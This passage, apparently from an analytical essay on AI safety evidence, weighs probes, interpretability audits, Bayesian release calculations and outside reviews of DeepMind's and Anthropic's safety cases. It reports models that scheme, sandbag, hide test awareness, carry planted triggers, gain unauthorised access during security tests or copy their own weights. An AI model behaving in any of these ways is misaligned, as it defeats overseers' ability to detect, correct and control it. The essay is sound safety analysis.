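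Even a tight bound of this kind does not show that a model never fails. At 99.92% accuracy, a model still gets about 13,000 of the 16.8 million inputs wrong. A proof also needs an exact definition of failure, which is the problem Christiano saw with verification.

For a larger model, researchers would first have to find the mechanism. A network with 1,000 components has 2¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰¹, subsets that could be the circuit for a behaviour. Search methods therefore take shortcuts, usually without any guarantee about inputs the researchers didn't try. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses neural network verification tools to find circuits that provably agree with the full model throughout a continuous region of inputs, such as all slightly altered versions of an image. Its methods can also guarantee that a circuit contains no unnecessary parts, under several definitions of "unnecessary".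 But its experiments used vision models, and a trigger could lie outside the region. Even within the region, the guarantee covers only whether the circuit matches the model, so someone still has to judge whether what the circuit does is safe.

### Searching for one property

An auditor who wants to rule out one property may not need to understand the whole model, and could train a probe for that property. Mahran shows why finding nothing with a probe may not be enough. If a probe gives two versions of the login program different scores, their activations must differ, so the model distinguishes them somewhere. But the model may still distinguish two versions that get the same score, because the probe reduces thousands of numbers to one and could miss any difference that doesn't affect the result. According to Mahran, a probe can show that the model doesn't distinguish them only if the probe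 preserves all the information in the representation it reads. Sparse autoencoders don't meet this condition because their reconstructions are incomplete.

Auditors could avoid this loss by comparing the full activations directly. But two different programs will almost always produce slightly different activations, so this comparison would show that the model distinguishes nearly everything. To learn whether the model uses a difference, auditors would have to study what later layers do with it, which again means looking for circuits.

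Srivastava reaches a more hopeful result about probes. Here the tester has a probe that detects whether an input has set off the model's trigger. The tester runs it on inputs from real use to estimate how common the trigger is, and uses test inputs to estimate how much harm the model does with and without it. According to Srivastava, it is enough to have m samples of each kind, where

m ≥ (18/(g²r²)) × ln(12/h).

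The symbols mean the following:

- g is the quality of the probe, which is the share of triggered inputs that it flags, plus the share of other inputs that it correctly doesn't flag, minus 1;
- r is the largest acceptable error in the estimate of average harm, on a scale from 0 to 1;
- h is the acceptable probability of a larger error.

A perfect probe has g = 1, and one that performs at chance has g = 0. With g = 0.9, r = 0.01 and h = 0.05, the formula gives about 1.2 million samples of each kind. Unlike the bounds for testers who see only outputs, this number doesn't depend on how rare the trigger is in tests.

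Much of this improvement comes from the samples of real use, which Srivastava's black-box tester didn't have. A tester who had them and could grade the model's outputs wouldn't need a probe. By a standard inequality, about 18,000 graded outputs would be enough for the same r and h. This comparison slightly favors grading, because Srivastava's formula gives a sufficient number for the probe, not the smallest possible one. The probe's advantage is that nobody has to grade outputs from real use.

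The formula also assumes that the tester knows g. Measuring g on the model being tested requires inputs known to set off the trigger, and a tester who has those has already found the problem. The tester could measure g on a model organism instead, but the probe may perform differently on the model being tested. The sample of real use must also be representative. If it lacks a kind of input that makes up 1% of real use, the estimate can be off by up to another 0.01.

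The proof also wrongly treats each estimate of harm as if it used all the test inputs. If one test input in a million contains the trigger, 1.2 million test inputs will contain it only about once, which isn't enough to estimate how much harm it causes. The proof's correction for an imperfect probe's mistakes is also flawed, because it works in general only if half the inputs contain the trigger and the probe's two error rates are equal. Suppose that 1% of inputs contain the trigger, in tests and in use, and that the model always does harm on those inputs and never on others. With a probe that is right 95% of the time on both kinds of input, g is 0.9. The true average harm is 0.01, but the proof's formulas give about −0.007, even with unlimited samples. That error is larger than the formula's error bound, r = 0.01, so testers shouldn't treat 1.2 million samples as a guarantee.

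Cryptographic results also exclude a universal detector of planted behaviour, since under standard assumptions people can plant behaviour that no efficient method will find.

### How much of a model someone would have to understand

In 2025, the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda argued that interpretability is unlikely to provide highly reliable safeguards against very advanced AI. Nanda had once believed that it was the only realistic way to get them. The usual argument for interpretability is that a deceptive model can produce whatever outputs people want to see, but its internal processes would be much harder to fake. Nanda objects that people who argue this way hold interpretability to a lower standard than tests of outputs. An auditor who finds no mechanism for deception may have missed it. Nanda also asks whether understanding 90%, 99% or 99.99% of a model would be enough if understanding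 all of it is impossible.

A likelihood ratio can measure how strongly a search that finds nothing suggests that a model has no harmful mechanism. Let c be the probability that a harmful mechanism, if there is one, lies in the part of the model that the auditor understands. If the auditor would always recognise it there and never raises a false alarm, the likelihood ratio is 1 − c. The search then cuts the odds of a harmful mechanism by a factor of 10 if c is 90%, and by a factor of 100 if c is 99%. But nobody knows how to measure c. Researchers usually report instead how much of the variation in activations they can explain, and a mechanism that is almost never active contributes almost nothing to that figure.

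One reply to Nanda avoids the need to prove a negative. If researchers understood 99.9% of a model, they could run only that part, which would remove any deception hidden in the rest without their having to find it. But the reduced model would have to work well enough to be useful. If it chose the same token as the original 99.9% of the time, it would match the original for 1,000 tokens in a row only about 37% of the time. Some differences would be harmless, but current substitutes, such as the one Ameisen and colleagues built, are much less accurate.

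Others in the discussion doubted that researchers are anywhere near this level of understanding. One wrote that existing explanations address small parts of models and account for perhaps 20% to 50% of those parts. Another pointed out that a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction can carry information that its labels omit, for example in exactly how active each feature is, so running the reconstruction could preserve behaviour that nobody had understood. The same commenter worried that many small rules that each make sense could still produce something unexpected together, but thought the idea would plausibly help if researchers could make it practical.

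Barez and colleagues call research aimed at complete mechanistic understanding "ambitious interpretability". In Olah's case for it, people wouldn't have to read millions of unrelated features, because features often come in families. Some language models appear to have features for a particular word fragment in a particular language. With 50,000 fragments and 100 languages, there could be 5 million such features, but a single rule with two variables would describe them all. A computer could check which features break the rule, and people could examine the exceptions. Olah also hopes that similar features and circuits recur across models, so that auditors wouldn't have to start again with each model.

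Superposition currently hides much of this structure in language models, and Olah acknowledges that the whole programme may fail. Nanda allows that huge numbers of AI systems working as researchers could change the outlook, perhaps by inspecting every feature in detail. Olah also takes this possibility seriously but would prefer an analysis that people can carry out themselves, because auditors who use one AI system to check another first need a reason to trust the system doing the checking.

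## Combining tests and internal evidence in a release decision

A reviewer deciding whether to release a model rarely has proof that it is safe. Usually the reviewer has some clean test results, and perhaps an audit of the model's internals that found nothing, and must judge how much risk remains. Bayes' rule can combine the two kinds of evidence, but only if the reviewer can estimate how likely each check is to miss a problem when the model has one.

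### A worked example

Suppose a company wants to release the code reviewer. Before any testing, the person assessing it thinks there is a 10% chance that it has a harmful property, such as a habit of approving flawed code from one contributor. The odds are 1 to 9, or 0.111. The model then passes a benchmark without a single failure. Let this result have the likelihood ratio that Kaur calculated for 520 clean prompts, 0.77:

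0.111 × 0.77 = 0.0856, which is a probability of 7.9%.

Next, auditors examine the model's internals and find nothing. Assume that they would detect the property 60% of the time if it were there, and would raise a false alarm on 10% of models without it. Finding nothing then has a likelihood ratio of (1 − 0.6)/(1 − 0.1), or 0.44:

0.0856 × 0.44 = 0.038, which is a probability of about 3.7%.

If the auditors had raised an alarm instead, the likelihood ratio would have been 0.6/0.1, or 6, and the probability would have risen to 34%.

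Multiplying the two ratios assumes that the audit works as well on harmful models that pass the benchmark as on other harmful models, which may be false. Suppose the auditors record activations only while the model answers the benchmark's own prompts, none of which involves the contributor, and the property does not affect those activations. The audit will then raise an alarm 10% of the time whether or not the property is present. The likelihood ratio with no alarm is 0.9/0.9, or 1, so the probability stays at 7.9%. If this is true of half of the harmful models that pass the benchmark, the audit's average detection rate for models that pass is 35%, and the probability falls to 5.8%.

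So before multiplying the two checks' failure probabilities, a reviewer should ask what could make both fail. An audit of the model's behaviour on real code reviews would probably share fewer blind spots with the benchmark than one that reuses the benchmark's prompts.

### How much depends on the detection rate

The assumed 60% largely determines the answer. The table keeps everything else in the example fixed.

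| Chance that the audit detects the property | Probability of the property after a clean audit |
|---|---|
| 10% | 7.9% |
| 13% | 7.6% |
| 42% | 5.2% |
| 60% | 3.7% |
| 90% | 0.9% |

The 13% and 42% rates are how often Anthropic's auditing agents found one planted objective when working alone and with pooled findings, respectively. The false alarm rate matters much less when the audit finds nothing. Raising it from zero to 30% changes the final probability only from 3.3% to 4.7%.

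The regulator described earlier would release a model only if the odds that it is risky were at most 1 to 100. If an audit with a 60% detection rate finds nothing, the odds are still about 1 to 26. To meet that limit, the audit would need to detect the property about 90% of the time, and nobody has shown that an audit can do this for a goal that arose by accident in training.

Repeating the audit helps less if the reviewer is unsure of its detection rate. Suppose the rate is equally likely to be 90% or 30%. One clean audit gives the same 3.7% probability that the property is present as before, because the average detection rate is 60%. A second clean audit lowers the probability to 2.6%, compared with 1.7% if the rate were known to be 60%. If the property is present and the first audit missed it, the detection rate is probably 30%, so the second audit is likely to miss it too.

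### The outside review of DeepMind's safety case

In 2025, Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that Gemini 2.5 Pro couldn't cause severe harm by scheming, meaning covertly pursuing aims that its developers didn't intend. DeepMind reasoned that a scheming model could cause severe harm only if it had both stealth on the level of the most skilled humans and situational awareness, which is an understanding of its own circumstances. It tested for both and concluded that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one.

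*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) reports that a team of six spent about four person-months looking for weaknesses in this argument. The team doubted that severe harm requires stealth. Two faulty software releases did serious damage without any need for concealment. In 2024, an update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012, a release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million.

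CrowdStrike is the better example because Knight Capital's loss falls below the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe financial harm. Both incidents show that one bad change can get past ordinary controls, but because they were accidents, they don't show how often a model trying to cause harm would get one past.

The reviewers asked whether the test results were more likely if Gemini lacked the relevant abilities than if it had them. They found moderate support for the claim that it does badly on the tasks DeepMind designed, but only weak support for the claim that it lacks those abilities in real use.

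This is likelihood-ratio reasoning, but the reviewers gave their verdicts in words because they considered the probabilities too subjective and the pieces of evidence overlapped. The main disagreement was also about whether the tests measured the right thing, which a formula can't settle. The two people who did the weighing found that it forced them to examine the evidence properly, but that the outputs weren't directly useful. The 3.7% in the worked example seems to call for the same caution, because the arithmetic is better for finding which assumption to question than for producing a reliable figure.

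The safety case needs only one of the two abilities to be missing, which seems to give it a margin for error, but the evidence on both could be wrong for the same reason. A model that underperformed on purpose could fail both sets of tests despite having both abilities, and the reviewers point out that DeepMind had not ruled out such sandbagging. The example where the audit added nothing had the same problem.

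Internal evidence played little part in this review. The safety case relied heavily on behavioural tests, and the reviewers worked mainly from published documents. One of their counterarguments is that the tests observe behaviour, while the claim is that a dangerous internal capability is absent. They also write that black-box tests alone can't give enough assurance for such a high-stakes decision.

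Yet most of their requests are about things other than interpretability. They want DeepMind to define severe harm and describe the system it is vouching for, including its tools and oversight. They also want to know what "internal deployment" means at a company with about 185,000 employees, and they want evidence about how DeepMind develops and manages the model, the kind of evidence that regulators of aircraft and medical devices ask for.

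### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low as of July 2026. Its first claim is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to evade oversight unnoticed. If this claim is wrong, many of the report's other reassuring observations also become weaker evidence, because a model that can hide misbehaviour would leave a clean record.

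METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed this part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

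That conclusion makes internal evidence secondary, since testers judge a model's capabilities mostly from its behavior. Jurkovic and colleagues also relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could assess Anthropic's account of any internal findings but did not examine the models themselves.

An argument that a model is safe because its capabilities are limited has to be made again for each new model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has a 3.7% chance of having a harmful goal and, if it has one, a 2% chance of being able to cause a catastrophe. The overall risk is about 0.07%. If the next model has the same chance of having a harmful goal but a 50% chance of being able to cause a catastrophe if it does, the risk is about 1.9%, or 25 times as high.

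The argument from limited capabilities appears to be getting weaker. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR had also agreed that the risk was low, again partly because of limited capabilities. Anthropic called that risk "very low". According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic had raised its estimate to "low" by August 2026, citing recent cybersecurity incidents. In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but found it plausible that these models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automating research.

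### What the law asks for

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, and to assess and reduce the risks. Developers can show that they comply by following a more specific code of practice. According to Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), the code's requirements include evaluating the risk of losing control of a model, using elicitation that minimises the chance of the model deceiving its testers, and allowing a safety margin for what the evaluations may have missed.

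California's SB 53 relies more on disclosure. Large developers must publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, including the risk of a model evading its developer's control, and must report critical safety incidents to the state. Seth and Sankarapu point out that an earlier bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed, would have required third parties to make safety determinations. SB 53 still addresses catastrophic risk but does not include that requirement.

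Neither law explicitly requires a developer to prove that a model has no hidden goal. Seth and Sankarapu's claim that governance "demands" such evidence therefore depends on what they think the laws presuppose. They distinguish what would satisfy a law from what an independent party could verify. A developer might comply by documenting its tests, even though nobody outside the company can check the safety claim the tests are meant to support.

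They use the term "audit gap" for the difference between the access that verification would need and the access that outsiders have. They think better access arrangements could close this gap for Article 55, but that the tools that outside evaluators now use at scale could not close it for SB 53.

Seth and Sankarapu say that behavioural evidence cannot verify that a system has no hidden goal, for much the same reason that Mahran gives about hidden abilities, which is that a perfectly concealed one would not affect the test results. This is right if verification means near-certainty, although a clean test can still make a hidden goal less likely. They accept behavioural evidence for more bounded claims, such as limits on demographic bias. They would substantially revise their view if, over the next two or three years, evaluators routinely caught hidden objectives before release without internal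 evidence.

They also propose a trial of internal evidence. A developer would support a claim about its model with three findings:

- a probe that predicts the relevant behaviour with an AUROC of at least 0.95;
- an intervention showing that particular components cause the behaviour;
- a comparison showing that the mechanism appeared during safety training.

An outside verifier would repeat the analysis in a secure computing environment, against thresholds fixed in advance, and publish the result even if it failed. Seth and Sankarapu think the probes and small-scale interventions are practical now for models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, but that the full trial isn't yet practical for the largest models.

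The fixed thresholds and compulsory publication are good ideas because they make it harder to report only flattering results. However, the trial covers only claims that a verifier can decide on a set of held-out examples. Seth and Sankarapu's example is the claim that a model refuses to help make biological weapons. Testers can already check much of this from outputs, whereas a set of examples can't decide whether the model has no hidden goal. The trial would show whether outsiders can reproduce internal evidence, but it would provide much less evidence about claims that something is absent, which are the reason for wanting internal evidence.

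### Access for outside evaluators

Apollo Research argues that external evaluators need to see inside models because models increasingly recognise tests. In its experiment with OpenAI, deleting o3's reasoning about being tested raised the rate of covert actions from 13.2% to 24.2%. This required editing the chain of thought, which ordinary access doesn't allow. Anthropic's internal tools found unstated awareness of being tested in 6.5% of cases for Claude Mythos Preview, while the model stated its awareness in only 0.8%. An evaluator who could read only the model's text would have missed most of this awareness.

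Apollo therefore asks that outside evaluators get at least the raw chain of thought, activations, permission to train the model further, and versions of it with weaker safety training. If a developer suppresses the model's awareness of being tested in its own evaluations, outside evaluators should be able to do the same. More generally, Apollo wants outside evaluators to have access equivalent to that of the developer's own team, unless the developer can show that they don't need it. It notes that the EU code already counts activations as part of adequate access for in-house evaluators.

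Apollo evaluates models for the leading developers, so it has an interest in better access. The argument for equal access is still persuasive, because an outsider can't check a steering result without being able to steer the model. But access doesn't establish a detection rate. The auditors in the sandbagging game had the models' weights and still misjudged most of them. Apollo also argues that activations are harder to disguise through training than outputs, which may be true but would need testing for each method.

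Evaluators with more access may also be unable to publish what they find. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic shared a large amount of non-public data. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust METR's judgement on points where experts might disagree.

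Cotra (2026), who works at METR, thinks talk of verification is premature because companies' current safety claims are too imprecise for anyone to confirm or refute. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra says outside investigators should instead produce new evidence and publish as much of it as they can, so that other scientists can form their own views and judge the evaluators as well. This would also help with the worked example, where someone who disagrees about the 60% needs to see how the auditors arrived at it.

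### The open-box fallacy

All of this assumes that people ought to look inside a model before trusting it with something important. Konrad, Adam and colleagues (2026), in *The Open-Box Fallacy*, reject this as a general condition for using AI. A hospital authorises a surgeon without a theory of how the surgeon's brain reaches decisions. It relies on examinations and supervised practice, watches the results, and can withdraw permission. They think that AI should likewise need permission for a particular use, under six conditions:

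- the permission covers a defined domain;
- someone independent can check the system;
- somebody monitors it after release;
- a named party is accountable;
- people affected by its decisions can challenge them;
- the authority can revoke the permission.

A system that lacks any one of these in a high-stakes domain shouldn't get permission, however well it does on the others. Permission is tied to a particular use because ability is so uneven across tasks. Konrad and colleagues cite an experiment in which AI helped consultants with many tasks but made them 19 percentage points less likely to solve one complex problem correctly.

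They count interpretability as one source of evidence among several, but they doubt that understanding a model is enough to make it safe to use. They cite a clinical study with a 53-point gap between how well researchers could detect information about hazards in a model's activations and how well its output reflected that information.

Much of this seems right for the code reviewer. People can run the programs it approves, fix the faults they find and stop using the reviewer if there are too many. The comparison with surgeons is weaker when a model might conceal something. Barrett and colleagues make a similar objection to comparing AI systems with human employees. They note that AI systems act faster and at larger scale, and that their failures are more likely to be correlated. If one surgeon turns out to be reckless, the hospital's other surgeons are probably still fine, but a hidden flaw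 in a model is present in every copy.

Konrad and colleagues therefore disagree with Seth and Sankarapu less than the titles of their papers suggest. Both papers treat internal evidence as useful but insufficient. They differ mainly over cases where a model's failures would be invisible or irreversible, because institutions can learn from a professional's mistakes only if they notice and survive them.

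### Whether internal evidence can persuade anyone

If the audit in the worked example had raised an alarm, the company might not have cancelled the release. Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* argues that evidence from internals alone probably wouldn't convince enough people to take an expensive step. In its example, a method flags an action as deliberately harmful, but no human can see how the action would do harm, even after an explanation. Decision-makers would be unlikely to act on the flag, even if the method had excellent theoretical and experimental support.

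This prediction about people doesn't weaken the evidence. An alarm that raises the probability of a harmful property from 8% to 34% is a good reason to investigate. But the model still probably lacks that property, so a manager could reasonably decide that the alarm alone doesn't justify cancelling the product.

Redwood Research suggests using internal methods to find behaviour that people can understand. For example, if internal findings point to one contributor's name, auditors can submit the same flawed program under that name and under others. If the reviewer approves it only under that name, the result is evidence that anyone can follow. Auditors should avoid searching too hard, though, because enough effort might make any model look bad. Internal evidence can also help interpret an incident, for example by showing whether a model that damaged research did so deliberately.

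It also suggests agreeing on the response beforehand. If a company has committed to delaying a release when a particular probe exceeds a particular level, nobody has to be persuaded to delay once that happens. This fits with Seth and Sankarapu's fixed thresholds and with the triggers that Konrad and colleagues want for revoking permission. Committing in advance also requires everyone to discuss the detection and false alarm rates before they know which answer would suit them.

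### Restricting use and watching after release

Some probability that the model has a harmful property will remain, whatever the evidence. A developer can restrict what the model can do, or release it and monitor it for problems.

Restriction can work even if nobody knows whether the property exists. If the company removes contributors' names before the reviewer sees the code, a habit triggered by a name can't operate, although one triggered by a contributor's style still could. Requiring a person to approve changes to login code would limit the damage in either case. These restrictions make the product less useful, and they protect only while people keep to them. Seth and Sankarapu distinguish such controls, which limit risk provided the safeguards hold, from internal evidence, which limits risk provided a claim about the model is true.

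Keeping a model from the public is a stricter restriction, but it may not address the main danger. Axios reports that Anthropic has no plan to release an internal system called Model 2, which appears to be more powerful than its top Mythos model. Yet Anthropic considers catastrophic harm from misalignment more likely to come from use inside the company than from outside customers. Withholding a model from the public does little to prevent it from sabotaging safety research internally.

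Monitoring preserves more of the model's usefulness, but it can catch a failure only after it happens. If monitoring catches each incident with a probability of 10%, there will be ten incidents on average by the time it catches one. Ten may be tolerable if the model reviews code and each incident is an approval of faulty code. Monitoring may also be less common than people assume. Konrad and colleagues cite a review of documents for AI medical devices approved in the US, which found that only 9% of the documents included a plan to study the device's performance after release.

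Even a determined search can take a long time to find every incident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during security tests, because a mistake had left the test environment connected to the internet. A first search of about 141,000 transcripts found three. Anthropic found the fourth, from January 2026, only in August, after noticing while collecting material for METR that the first search had missed a set of transcripts.

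Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant. This search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. Finding all four known cases is encouraging but statistically compatible with a detection rate as low as 47%. All four came from tests built by the same partner, so the search might do worse on other kinds of incidents.

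The choice between restricting a model and monitoring it depends largely on whether the harm can be undone. If an AI code reviewer approves a flawed login program, the company can withdraw the reviewer and repair the program. But the company may be unable to withdraw a model that has copied its own weights to servers outside the company's control, so the restriction has to be in place beforehand.
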